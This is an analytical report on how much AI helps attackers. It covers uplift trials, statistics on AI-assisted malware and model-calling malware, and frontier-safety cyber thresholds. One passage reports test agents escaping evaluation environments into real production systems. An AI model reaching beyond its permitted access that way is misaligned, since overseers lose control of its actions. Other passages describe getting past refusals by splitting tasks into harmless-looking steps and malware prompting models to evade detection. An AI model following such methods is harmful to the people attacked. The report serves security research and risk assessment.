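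In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that safety testing relies too heavily on static benchmarks and should measure harmful uplift in tests with people. A benchmark score can mislead because a model may answer questions that a beginner would never think to ask, or solve a task that the beginner could have solved with a search engine.

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) reports an early trial at Meta in which 62 volunteers from the company, both novices and experts, attempted hacking challenges with Llama 3 405B as a chatbot assistant. Completion rates were not significantly higher than in a baseline where participants had search engines, meaning that chance could plausibly explain any overall difference. Novices benefited slightly. The researchers say the volunteers' success varied so much that the study could detect only large effects.

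### RAND's trial of 157 people

AISI commissioned a larger trial from RAND, a nonprofit research organisation. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which ran between September 2025 and January 2026 and recruited 157 participants. Half of them had access to AI. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all leading models in 2025.

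Participants worked on three attack chains, each a series of tasks that make up a complete attack. The tasks involved operating on a network, exploiting an operating system, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. RAND sorted participants into skill tiers to compare novices with technical participants, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity.

On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. Across the chains and skill tiers, the uplift estimates were generally not statistically significant.

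Among participants who completed a challenge, novices with AI finished 2.2 times as fast as novices without it, and technical participants with AI finished 1.4 times as fast as those without it. These differences were not significant either. They are also harder to interpret than the completion rates because they exclude everyone who failed, so the remaining groups can differ in skill despite random assignment. For example, if AI helped some weaker novices finish slowly, the comparison would understate how much AI speeds novices up.

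Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning AI gave people some basic skills and perhaps the motivation to keep going. They therefore advise companies to prepare for more persistent attackers. A beginner who would have given up after ten minutes might now try for an afternoon, even if the attack still fails.

### What a null result can rule out

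"Not significant" is easy to misread as "no effect". A confidence interval is more informative, since it gives the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. RAND's summary prints its estimates without intervals and doesn't give the size of each skill tier, but the total of 157 is enough for a rough calculation. For a difference between two completion rates, the 95% interval extends on either side of the estimate by about:

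1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two completion rates, and n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. With groups of 78 and 79 people and completion rates near 50%, the margin is about 16 points. An observed uplift of 5 points would be consistent with any true uplift from −11 to 21 points.

The margin of error is wider for novices alone. Suppose half the participants were novices, split into two groups of 39, and about half of them completed the easiest chain. The margin would be about 22 points, so the estimate of 18 points would be consistent with a true effect anywhere from −4 to 40 points. The result wouldn't be significant because that range includes zero. But the range also includes a rise in completion from 30% to 70%, so a trial like this can't show that AI failed to help novices with easy attacks.

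It also would not provide much evidence that novices gained more than technical participants. The two estimates differ by 13 points, and the margin of error on that difference would be about 31 points if both tiers were this size.

Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect that exists. If the true uplift for novices were 18 points, a trial with 39 novices in each group would find a significant result just over a third of the time. Raising the power to 80%, a common target, would take about 120 novices in each group.

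The null result on the harder chains is more informative, because margins of error shrink when nearly everyone fails. A biology trial with almost as many participants shows roughly how much. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 5.2% of people with language models completed a laboratory workflow, compared with 6.6% of people with only the internet. With 153 participants, that is about four people compared with five. The formula gives an interval of roughly −9 to 6 percentage points for the difference, so a large improvement in completion is unlikely. RAND's harder chains probably support a similar conclusion about the chatbots of 2025. However, a completion rate does not distinguish between someone who stopped one step from the end and someone who never started.

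Other misuse trials have been even smaller. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, lists one trial with 30 experts in three groups and another with eight participants. Neither found significant uplift. With ten people in each group and completion rates near 50%, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two groups is about 44 percentage points.

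A trial needs more people to detect a smaller effect, but developers haven't always said how small an effect their trials need to detect. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one framework for relying on uplift trials to identify "material uplift" without defining how much uplift is material.

### Counting steps instead of completed attacks

A trial can get more information from the same number of people by measuring partial progress. *Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, did this with 38 novices, who made 101 attempts at eight tasks. "Script kiddie" is a dismissive name for a low-skilled attacker who relies on other people's code. The researchers broke each task into steps and had experts check that the steps were feasible.

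Participants helped by code from mid-2025 models got 0.88 of a step further on average than those who had only the internet. The 95% interval runs from 0.16 to 1.71 steps, which excludes zero but is consistent with anything from almost no practical difference to a gain of nearly two steps.

A second analysis, which compared the groups task by task, was less conclusive. The group with the code completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks. If each task were a coin toss, a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would happen about 7% of the time. The researchers also estimated a 59% chance that a random participant with the code would do better than a random participant without it, with an interval from 46% to 72%, where 50% would mean no difference. They attribute the wide interval to having only eight tasks.

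Weaker participants seemed to gain the most. Among people who worked both with and without the code, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of the gap to the top performers. This fits RAND's larger estimate for novices, but some of the gain could be regression to the mean, since people who do unusually badly on one task tend to do better on the next even without help. The two studies don't conflict, because someone can get a step further and still be far from completing an attack. Together they suggest that the models of 2025 gave beginners modest help, mostly near the start.

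### How refusals change the result

In RAND's trial, half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request. Of those, 40% (about 16 people, or a fifth of the AI group) needed three or more follow-ups. Aguirre and colleagues say this made participants less efficient.

The trial therefore measured the uplift from models with their safeguards on. That is the right measure of what a member of the public can get from a commercial chatbot, but it understates how much the same model could help someone who had removed the safeguards. If a model refused half the participants, giving them no uplift, and raised completion by 20 percentage points for the other half, the measured uplift would be 10 points.

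Comparing the half of participants who met refusals with the other half wouldn't show how much the model would have helped without refusals, because people who got further may have asked for more obviously harmful things. Refusals could even be more common among the most successful participants. A better design would randomly assign people to a model with safeguards, the same model without them, or no model. The trial with 30 experts in the table of weapons studies had three groups and used both the ordinary Claude 3 and a version trained only to be helpful, but it was too small to reveal much about the difference.

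Refusal rates also depend on how users present a request. Che and colleagues tested ten models and found that they rarely refused a task split into harmless-looking steps, even when the same models identified the danger in a separate evaluation. Most of the models also wrote complete, working code. A more practised user might meet fewer refusals than the participants in RAND's trial did.

### RAND's retest with AI agents

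By April 2026, RAND's challenges were no longer hard for AI. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on them, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. An agent can run commands and react to the results itself, whereas a chatbot tells a person what to try. The agents solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Participants in RAND's trial had eight hours, and nearly all of them failed the harder challenges.

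The researchers used simple instructions that contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking. They stepped in only a little, to deal with processes that had stopped responding. One model saved time and money because a different model had already partly broken into the target in an earlier run, so the times and costs may be slightly too low.

The retest doesn't overturn the trial's findings about the chatbots of 2025. It had no participants and no control group, and because it both used newer models and let them act for themselves, it can't show how much of the improvement came from each change.

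The trial is a poor guide to what attackers can do now. Almost nobody completed the harder chains without AI. If beginners can get an agent to do what the researchers got it to do, AI must raise their success rate on those chains by close to 100 percentage points. Even a tiny trial could confirm an effect that large. If six of eight beginners succeeded with an agent and none of eight succeeded without one, a gap that wide would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if the agent made no difference.

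RAND didn't test its assumption that beginners could do this. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code now has these abilities. They concede that installing and running it may still daunt some people, but they expect that to change quickly, partly because chatbots can help. But the people who ran the retest had also designed the original challenges, so they could probably tell a stuck process from a slow one more easily than a beginner could.

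Research on hacking competitions suggests why the chatbots helped less than their abilities implied. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) found that experts gave the AI more technical detail and got better results, while novices wrote poor prompts that led to errors and failed tasks. Many teams planned to work alongside the AI but instead handed it entire tasks. Good prompts matter less with an agent that needs only a plain description of the goal, so such an agent would help novices most.

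The biology trial has also aged. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the 2025 models had often given incorrect advice, while 2026 models gave more accurate advice. Better advice doesn't prove that a new group of novices would succeed, but it removes one explanation for the original failure. Trials take months to run and publish, and RAND's retest came out only four weeks after the trial. Even the retest is dated, since newer models have beaten AISI's hardest range, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*.

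### Large gains among experienced testers

In *Beyond Automation*, a trial from November 2026, Yu, Zhang and colleagues did give people an agent. They recruited 40 people with experience of penetration testing, which means attacking a network with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. They paired people with similar experience and randomly chose which member of each pair could use AI. Everyone, with or without AI, had eight hours, an identical copy of the target network and a computer running Kali, a version of Linux that comes with the standard hacking tools a tester would normally use.

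Participants in the AI group used Claude Code with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Yu and colleagues chose this combination partly because its safeguards rarely interrupted authorised testing, so refusals should have reduced the uplift much less than in RAND's trial. The model cost roughly $7.50 per person, about 5% of what each participant earned. The researchers also ran the agent once without a person directing it.

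| Result | 20 people with the agent | 20 people without AI | Agent alone, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 65.95 | 26.75 | 76 |
| Average number of confirmed findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Reached the internal network | 13 | 3 | no |
| Acted outside the permitted targets | 15 | 2 | yes |

The score weights each finding by how serious it is. In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with AI had both the higher score and more findings, which would happen by chance less than one time in 1,000.

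The share of people who broke through to the internal network rose by 50 percentage points, from 15% to 65%. The formula used for RAND's trial gives a rough interval of 24 to 76 points for this increase. Yu and colleagues had about a quarter as many participants as RAND, but the effect was large enough for them to detect.

AI didn't replace expertise, however. The highest score was 158, by someone working without AI, and the best score with AI was 135. The people without AI also made 16 findings that the other group missed, 11 of them in the two most serious categories. The agent working alone collected many findings on the outer part of the network but never got inside. In several successful runs, a person had told the agent to give up on one target and try another.

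That failure seems to conflict with RAND's retest, in which agents needed almost no guidance, but the tests differed. Yu and colleagues used a different model on a larger target with many possible routes, and they ran it alone only once. RAND's challenges had a defined goal, so an agent could check its progress. Real intrusions range between these extremes, and attacking a company with one obvious unpatched flaw may be more like RAND's challenges.

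Every participant had done penetration testing before, so the trial doesn't show what a beginner would have achieved. It also involved only one network and one model.

### Whether any of the trials tested evasion

None of these trials measured whether participants avoided detection. Wan and colleagues measured progress through hacking challenges, and Che and colleagues counted completed steps. Sperisen and colleagues describe challenges like RAND's as passive, vulnerable systems, and call for tests with active defenders who can detect an attack and respond. This limit applies to both the original trial and the retest, which used the same challenges.

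Yu and colleagues came slightly closer to testing evasion. Their network included a web application firewall, which filters requests sent to websites and may have blocked some attacks. But they didn't report how often it blocked each group's attacks or score participants on avoiding it. This kind of firewall also examines web traffic rather than malware running on a computer.

The trials therefore measure how much AI helps people exploit systems, which bears only indirectly on evasion. If beginners can't break into an undefended system, it hardly matters whether they can hide from EDR. Once an agent can break in for them, as RAND's retest suggests, detection becomes one of the main obstacles left. A beginner might then gain a great deal against a company that leaves old flaws unpatched and monitors nothing, but much less against one with good monitoring.

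Some of Yu and colleagues' results suggest that AI could make an attacker easier to notice. Participants with AI scanned or attacked something outside the permitted targets 505 times, compared with 8 times for those without it. Four people accounted for 87% of the AI group's total, but excluding them and their matched partners, 11 of 16 people with AI still did this at least once, compared with 2 of 16 without it. In a monitored network, any of these actions could have set off an alert.

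The attacks with AI also resembled one another. Of the 13 people with AI who reached the internal network, 12 first got in through the same web application. Two of the three people who got there without AI used a network gateway instead, a route that never worked for the AI group. If attackers who use the same model tend to choose the same way in, defenders may know better where to look. But the web application could have been the easiest way in, and three people are too few to show how attackers without AI usually behave.

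Neither pattern can replace a test with a working detector. *BypassGym* (November 2026), a benchmark, does test AI agents against real endpoint defences, and finds that success varies with both the model and the EDR product. It doesn't compare groups of people with and without AI, so it doesn't measure uplift.

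## AI-assisted malware found in real attacks

Security companies collect malware that people submit for analysis, and their products log the malware that reaches customers' computers. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) compares these two sources. Of 405 malicious files with some link to AI, only 12 were found on computers running the company's endpoint software, which raised alerts about all 12.

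Unit 42 concludes that AI changes how attackers write malware but doesn't help it evade detection. Twelve files are weak evidence for that, especially given how they ended up in the collection.

### The 12 files on customers' computers

Unit 42 took the 405 files from published research, VirusTotal and its own analysis service. It included any file in which AI had a role in how the file worked, helped with delivery or only appeared in the branding, so the collection ranges from ransomware directed by a language model to cryptocurrency miners with "ChatGPT" in the filename.

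Most of the other 393 files were researchers' demonstrations, samples that companies used to test their own defences, or ordinary malware that used an AI brand's name. Many of the demonstrations could attack only the computer they ran on or a private test network, so they were never going to reach a customer. The 3% figure therefore mostly reflects what people upload to malware collections.

The 12 files belong to five families. Most are FunkSec ransomware, and the other four families contributed one file each. Several research teams believe FunkSec's developers wrote it partly with a language model. Unit 42's text mentions seven FunkSec variants, but its table lists eight, and only eight brings the total to 12.

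The FunkSec developers reportedly compiled seven builds in six days in January 2025, and Unit 42 thinks this pace suggests help from an AI model. This is weak evidence because a programmer can make a few small changes and compile several builds in an afternoon.

The other four files have looser links to AI. Unit 42 included one because it arrived alongside AI-branded lures, and another because earlier reporting had connected its delivery to AI. A third posed as a Dropbox installer and the fourth as a recipe app. The study's evidence on whether model-written malware gets past the company's product therefore comes mainly from FunkSec.

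The number of files also doesn't measure how widely each one spread. The recipe app alone reached more than 50 organisations and set off over 9,600 alerts. Static detection missed it at first because it carried an apparently legitimate digital signature, but behavioural checks and cloud analysis flagged it. Unit 42 reports that the app never ran successfully on a protected computer.

### What 12 out of 12 can establish

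If a product misses a share m of such files, and the files are independent, the chance that it detects all 12 is:

(1 − m)^12

A product that misses 22% of such files still has a 5% chance of detecting all 12, so a perfect score is compatible with missing about one in five. The files also aren't independent, because the FunkSec variants share most of their code and a product that recognises one will probably recognise the rest. Treating the five families as five trials raises the miss rate compatible with a perfect score to about 45%.

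The endpoint records are also old. They run from December 2024 to June 2025, ending more than a year before publication and predating every model in Irregular's tests. Unit 42 doesn't date the 405 files. Any that attackers created after June 2025 could not have appeared in those records, which would make the 3% figure too low.

Unit 42 sees only its own customers, who pay for EDR and probably have better defences than most potential victims. But the company searched its endpoint records separately from its alerts, so it could have found listed files that ran without triggering an alert, not only those the product caught.

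But the study could only count malware that investigators had found and linked to AI. Suppose attackers used 1,000 model-written programs and a product missed 100 of them. If investigators later found ten of those 100, the known cases would show 900 detections out of 910, a rate of about 99%, when the real rate was 90%.

### Arctic Wolf's 22,331 files

In 2026, the security company Arctic Wolf reached a seemingly opposite result. It searched malware repositories for files with signs of AI use and collected 22,331 between February 2025 and February 2026. About 8,700 of the files (39%) had no detections from signature-based antivirus products when they were collected, while 16% had 40 or more.

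Arctic Wolf thinks the undetected files suggest "active evasion or novel construction". Novelty alone could explain many of them, and the company gives no comparable figure for new human-written scripts.

Some of the files may also have gone undetected because they were harmless. Emoji in scripts or other code accounted for 39% of the matches with Arctic Wolf's search rules. Harmless scripts that hobbyists write with a chatbot can also contain emoji, and people upload plenty of harmless files to malware repositories. Arctic Wolf treats the matches as malware, but its analysts selected only 92 scripts for manual review. Some of the samples called components that don't exist and crashed before doing anything.

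The company linked only 1.4% of the files, or about 310, to known targeted attacks, known attackers or financially motivated criminal groups. It attributed the overwhelming majority to unknown or less skilled people. For most of these files, there is no evidence that anyone used them against a victim.

Arctic Wolf also says that malicious use surged after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Its monthly count rose from 155 files in February to 1,441 in March, but it has no data from before the release for comparison. From March onwards the count stayed between about 1,300 and 2,450 with no clear upward trend, even though models improved a great deal over the year.

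### How both findings can be true

*Fake AI, real malware*, from a third vendor, Sophos, helps connect the two studies. It reviews 38 incidents from July 2025 to June 2026, most of them from the company's monitoring service.

| Study | What it examined | Period of the data | Detection result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 42 | 405 files, 12 of them on customers' computers | December 2024 to June 2025 | Full endpoint product raised alerts about all 12 |
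| Arctic Wolf | 22,331 files from malware repositories | February 2025 to February 2026 | No signature-based detections for 39% at collection |
| Sophos | 38 incidents | July 2025 to June 2026 | No overall rate |

Arctic Wolf's 39% figure is for static detection on the day of collection, while Unit 42's 100% is for a full product with behavioural and cloud-based checks. The recipe app, for instance, got past static detection but not the other checks. All 12 files could have raised alerts in the full product even if signature-based detection had missed five of them when they were new.

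The studies also count different kinds of files. A repository holds experiments, broken scripts and other programs that may never reach a victim, whereas all 12 of Unit 42's files reached a customer. Timing may add to the gap, because an alert that came days after a file arrived would still count as a detection, and Unit 42 doesn't report how soon the alerts came.

Arctic Wolf's laboratory test fits this explanation. Its analysts tested a subset of the samples against the company's products, which blocked "the majority" before they could run and also detected later activity. The company does not say how many samples it tested or how many got through.

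Attackers used AI as a tool in three of the 38 incidents Sophos found, though the evidence for one of them is only circumstantial. In the other 35, attackers abused AI brands or products, usually by offering fake installers, and 26 cases used the Claude name.

Routine records can easily miss this kind of use. Sophos started with 86 cases that staff had tagged for AI involvement and confirmed 34. It then added four from its analysts' investigations. These included all three cases in which attackers seemed to have used AI as a tool, so the tags alone would have missed all three.

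Another 25 of the tagged cases were false alarms, in which legitimate AI developer tools triggered behavioural detection. If these tools keep triggering it, security teams may have to loosen their rules or accept more false alarms, and either could help an attacker hide.

### Malware that calls a model while it runs

Malware can also contact a model while running and use the reply as code or commands. In principle this makes it harder to recognise, because part of the program doesn't exist until it runs. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described the first malware of this kind that the company's threat intelligence group had found. The two best-known examples were at very different stages.

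PROMPTFLUX is malware that prompts Google's Gemini model to rewrite its code so that antivirus products won't recognise it. Google, which found it in June 2025, classed it as experimental and disabled the accounts and other resources connected to it. Some of its features were unfinished, its author had switched off the function that would install the rewritten code, and it couldn't compromise a victim's computer. It therefore shows that someone wanted to use a model to help malware evade detection, but not that the method worked.

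According to Axios' *AI-powered malware is here*, Google's researchers found PROMPTFLUX by searching VirusTotal uploads for programs that contacted Gemini. PROMPTFLUX's connection to Gemini was meant to help it hide. The malware's author had been uploading new versions, probably to see whether antivirus engines detected them.

PROMPTSTEAL got much further. Google says APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, used it against Ukraine, though Recorded Future's *AI Malware* describes that attribution as only moderately confident. Ukrainian authorities call the malware LAMEHUG. It prompted an openly available model to generate commands for gathering system information and copying documents, ran them, and sent the results to the attackers. Google said this was the first time it had seen malware query a language model in live operations.

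A programmer could have written such commands into the malware in advance, so the model's contribution to the theft looks small. Google describes what PROMPTSTEAL collected but doesn't say whether the victims' security products detected it. PROMPTSTEAL's developers later added obfuscation to new versions, which suggests that they didn't think the model hid the malware well enough.

Malware can also gain nothing from calling a model. In March 2026 Unit 42 described a working information stealer that contacted GPT-3.5 through four functions, none of which improved how it operated. For example, the malware logged the model's suggestions for avoiding detection but did not carry them out. Unit 42 called this "AI theater". The calls also created extra activity that defenders were likely to notice.

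A second program in the same analysis did act on the model's answer. Before installing anything, it used GPT-4 to judge whether a computer looked safe to infect, and the log entries that Unit 42 published include two answers advising against infection. Malware authors have long written fixed rules for this decision. The analysis doesn't compare the two methods, so it is unclear whether using GPT-4 led to better decisions.

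When Sophos published its review, it had not confirmed any case in its own records of malware calling a model at runtime.

### What Google has reported since

The February edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) added HONESTCUE, malware that prompts Gemini to write part of its code. The samples seemed to come from one person or a small group still testing the idea. Google had not yet seen state-backed groups achieve "breakthrough capabilities" with AI, although several regularly used Gemini to write and debug code.

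The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) gives the clearest example of attackers using a model to evade detection in real operations. Russia-linked attackers used two programs, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, against Ukrainian organisations. Both contained model-written code meant to disguise their purpose. Analysts recognised the disguise in CANFAIL from comments in the code. Google doesn't report whether the disguise lowered detection, or compare it with an ordinary obfuscator.

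In September, ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* described a case from Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) in which attackers used AI agents to compromise a cloud resource. In under six hours, the agents helped them plan, build and run a campaign to steal large numbers of login details.

Google subtitled its November tracker "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold". Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that the hackers used an AI system to carry out the attack without human direction. Markovic (2026) adds in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* that the system exploited flaws that already had patches. Only targets that had not installed the patches were vulnerable, though many organisations are slow to install them.

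Otto reports Google's assessment that these tools trade stealth for speed and leave noisy traces even when they succeed. This assessment resembles Irregular's flat evasion scores and the results of Yu and colleagues' trial, in which testers using AI took many out-of-bounds actions.

Models have also reached real systems by accident during tests. Sophos describes how OpenAI's test agents escaped a research environment and entered production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three in which a model had entered real systems. According to Sophos, detections already in place caught the activity at both companies. These incidents usefully supplement test ranges because the defences were real, but nobody had told the models to attack those systems while staying hidden.

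### Model-written tools in ordinary intrusions

Most of the confirmed cases are less dramatic. Huntress' *Analyzing AI-Augmented Network Enumeration* describes an intrusion on 3 June 2026 in which an attacker used stolen login details to enter a Windows server. Within minutes the attacker ran a script, almost certainly written by a model, that listed the network's users and computers. About half an hour later they brought in a legitimate file-transfer program that criminals often use to steal data.

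Huntress says the attack followed a familiar pattern. The script was new, so tools that look for known files had no record of it, whereas they would have detected a popular mapping tool. This is a plausible advantage over ready-made tools, but Huntress didn't scan the script with antivirus products or compare it with a human-written one.

The attacker also did not seem to care much about staying hidden. Huntress calls the script noisy and says it made no attempt to conceal what it did. Later in the same intrusion, the attacker ran a well-known tool. It seems more likely that the attacker used the model to save effort than to evade detection.

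The company recovered the script from the server's activity logs and shows that its monitoring system flagged the behaviour, but doesn't say when the first alert came. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Vibe-Coded Malware Caught in Active Directory Attack* that the attacker went on to extract data, so detection either came too late to prevent the theft or didn't lead to a quick enough response.

The clearest case of AI authorship comes from Sophos, which found a remote-control program's source code and change history. An account named "claude" had contributed to the code alongside the human developer. The attacker had entered a financial company through a device that the monitoring service didn't cover. When the attacker moved to protected devices, behavioural detection flagged the program on arrival.

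Sophos also describes a ransomware attack in which AI may have written some of the tools. The ransomware encrypted its own ransom note, so the victim couldn't read the demand. This looks like a careless mistake by a person or a model, but the program still ran and encrypted files. Sophos doesn't say whether its software was protecting the affected machines, so the case can't be counted as a success or a failure for detection.

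IBM found another example, which it named Slopoly. According to VPN Central's *IBM finds ‘Slopoly,’ likely AI-generated malware linked to Hive0163 ransomware attack*, IBM considered the program technically mediocre but probably AI-generated. It was evidently good enough for a ransomware group, which installed it on a server it had already infected by other means and used it alongside several conventional tools.

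### How analysts decide that a model wrote the code

A development record like the one Sophos found is strong evidence of AI assistance, but analysts rarely have one, so they usually look for text left over from a conversation with a model. Arctic Wolf found citation markers from DeepSeek's web-search mode in working code, and Huntress found an example server name the attacker had forgotten to replace.

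Other signs are stylistic, such as long explanatory comments, emoji, colourful screen output or an unusual number of backup methods. These are weaker evidence because people write this way too, and models learned the style from them. A call to a model inside a program proves that the program uses AI, but not that AI wrote it. Unit 42 couldn't establish whether AI wrote the two programs it examined, even though both contacted OpenAI's models.

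How much a stylistic sign proves depends on how common model-written code already is. The share of flagged scripts that a model really wrote is:

p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of all scripts that models write, s is the share of model-written scripts that have the sign, and f is the share of human-written scripts that have it. In an invented example, the sign appears in 60% of model-written scripts and 5% of human-written ones. If models write a tenth of all scripts, 57% of the scripts with the sign are model-written. If models write half, 92% are. An analyst who doesn't know p therefore can't reliably estimate the probability that a model wrote a script with the sign.

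Searches can also miss AI-assisted malware, because attackers can delete comments and compiling a program normally removes them. The known examples therefore likely over-represent scripts by careless people. This may partly explain why Arctic Wolf traced so few files to established groups, since a skilled group that cleaned up its code might never match the search rules. The malware that best hides its AI origins may also be best at evading detection, and it would be missing from all of these collections.

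Signs of AI use also don't show what the model contributed. In May 2026 Google said it had "high confidence" that criminals had used a model to find and exploit a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool. The evidence included instructional comments, a textbook layout and an invented severity score in the exploit script. These suggest that a model wrote the script, but a person could have found the flaw and then asked a model to write the code. Google also said that models are good at finding this kind of flaw, which makes its conclusion more plausible but doesn't prove it.

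The distinction between AI-assisted malware and other malware may soon matter less. ITPro quotes John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat group, saying "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity". If he is right, most new malware is AI-assisted to some degree, and a collection of files with visible signs of AI is a small, unusual sample of it.

### What criminals say about AI

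Criminal forums can reveal attackers' intentions even when their malware hasn't been found. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes forum users discussing AI's potential and claiming to have built malware with it, but many of the claims were unverified, and some users were sceptical. People who sell criminal tools have a reason to exaggerate, and users who have found something that works may keep it to themselves.

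Google found that the market for criminal AI tools had matured in 2025, with free versions, subscriptions and extra features at higher prices. Sellers advertised almost every notable tool for phishing, and some also for writing malware. These advertisements show that sellers expect demand, but not that the malware avoids detection. The sellers of one tool, Xanthorox, claimed that it ran its own model, but Google found that it relied on commercial models whose safeguards had been bypassed.

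Private messages are better evidence of what attackers use. According to Sophos, leaked chats from one ransomware group show a member promoting an open model without safeguards in April 2026. Developers of hosted models, by contrast, can sometimes see an attack being prepared. An Iranian group gave Gemini a script containing its server address and encryption key, which helped Google disrupt the campaign. Developers' misuse reports therefore cover the attackers who use their services, and probably cover the less cautious ones best.

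### What vendors gain from either story

Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies that sell protection, and they can profit from opposite conclusions. They can use findings that AI-generated malware evades signature detection to sell behavioural detection, and findings that existing products already stop AI-assisted malware to sell those products.

Huntress uses both arguments, warning that AI lets unskilled attackers create "highly capable, evasive tooling" and then presenting its monitoring system as the answer. But the script it describes was noisy and didn't try to hide, which hardly supports the word "evasive". On the same day as its November tracker, Google published *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which promotes a Gemini-based defence product. Google also has an interest as a model developer, because each account it shuts down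 is a chance to show that its safeguards work.

Unit 42 has likewise presented AI malware as largely experimental, while its *AI, Automation and Attacks* calls AI a "force multiplier" for attackers. These positions are compatible because the first concerns the malware that reaches customers and the second concerns the speed of attacks.

The vendors have a commercial interest, but their findings may still be true, and the less exciting ones deserve extra weight. Sophos calls its evidence of AI-written ransomware circumstantial, and Unit 42 says most of its collection never reached a customer. The vendors' claims about their own detection rates need more outside checking. An independent laboratory such as AV-Comparatives could check them by testing the vendors' products against AI-assisted and conventional malware of the same age.

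## What the results mean for dangerous-capability thresholds

AI developers have to decide how far to restrict each new model before they release it, even if no independent laboratory has settled how well model-written malware evades detection. Some developers tie that decision to capability thresholds. None of the main cyber thresholds mentions malware evasion, so a result about evasion counts toward a threshold only if it shows that a model can do, or help with, something the threshold does mention.

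### What each threshold covers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two cybersecurity levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do this by automating complete attacks on reasonably well-protected systems, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations. OpenAI must have strong safeguards against misuse in place before it releases such a model.

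A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if it can, without human help, find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity for many well-protected critical systems. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets given only a broad goal. At this level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development as well as before release.

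Both cyber levels mainly describe what a model can do alone. OpenAI's High threshold for biology instead depends on how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021. A trial that compares people with and without AI measures this kind of help, so it fits the biology threshold better than the cyber ones.

Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the cyber threshold if it helps people with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. The company also uses alert thresholds to identify models that may be getting close.

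The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but none specifically for cyberattacks. Anthropic can still restrict a model because of its hacking ability, as it did when it gave only selected organisations access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic uses separate documents to address legal requirements that go beyond the policy.

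The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, includes cyber offence among the risks that developers of the most capable models should assess. The code sets no common threshold, and each developer sets its own risk levels. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how its practices align with the code and with Californian law. The framework defines cyber offence as the risk of enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for example by making it much easier for malicious people to start or by greatly increasing the damage they can do.

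| Threshold or risk | Model alone, or help to people | Is avoiding detection part of it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Mostly alone | Implied for complete attacks, not for exploits |
| OpenAI, Critical | Alone | Implied for attack strategies, not for exploits |
| Google DeepMind, cyber | Help to people | Not named |
| Anthropic | No cyber threshold | No cyber threshold |
| EU code, cyber offence | Help to people, or greater impact | Not named |

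Whether a model must evade detection to automate attacks on hardened targets depends on what "hardened" means. In its safety report on GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI described a hardened target as one where defences and monitoring could disrupt the model. On that reading, the model must either avoid detection or finish before anyone responds. But a model can reach either level through exploits alone, in which case its ability to hide doesn't matter.

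Most of the malware in the rewriting experiments is also far from what OpenAI's thresholds are meant to cover. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs into hundreds of billions of dollars. Its threat model for GPT-5.3-Codex separates sustained campaigns from "conventional cyber abuse", which includes basic malware and opportunistic ransomware. OpenAI's safeguards still go beyond these thresholds, because it trains its models to refuse to write malware.

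### Why OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High

OpenAI reviewed past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and concluded that each required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating a complete attack, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid discovery. It chose professional-level hacking puzzles to test exploit-finding, Cyber Range to test complete attacks, and CVE-Bench to test consistency.

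A model that failed any of the three tests would lack a skill that High seemed to require, so OpenAI could rule High out. OpenAI called good results on all three "necessary but not sufficient" for High. The puzzles follow scripted paths, CVE-Bench covers only web applications, and Cyber Range has no defenders to interrupt an attack.

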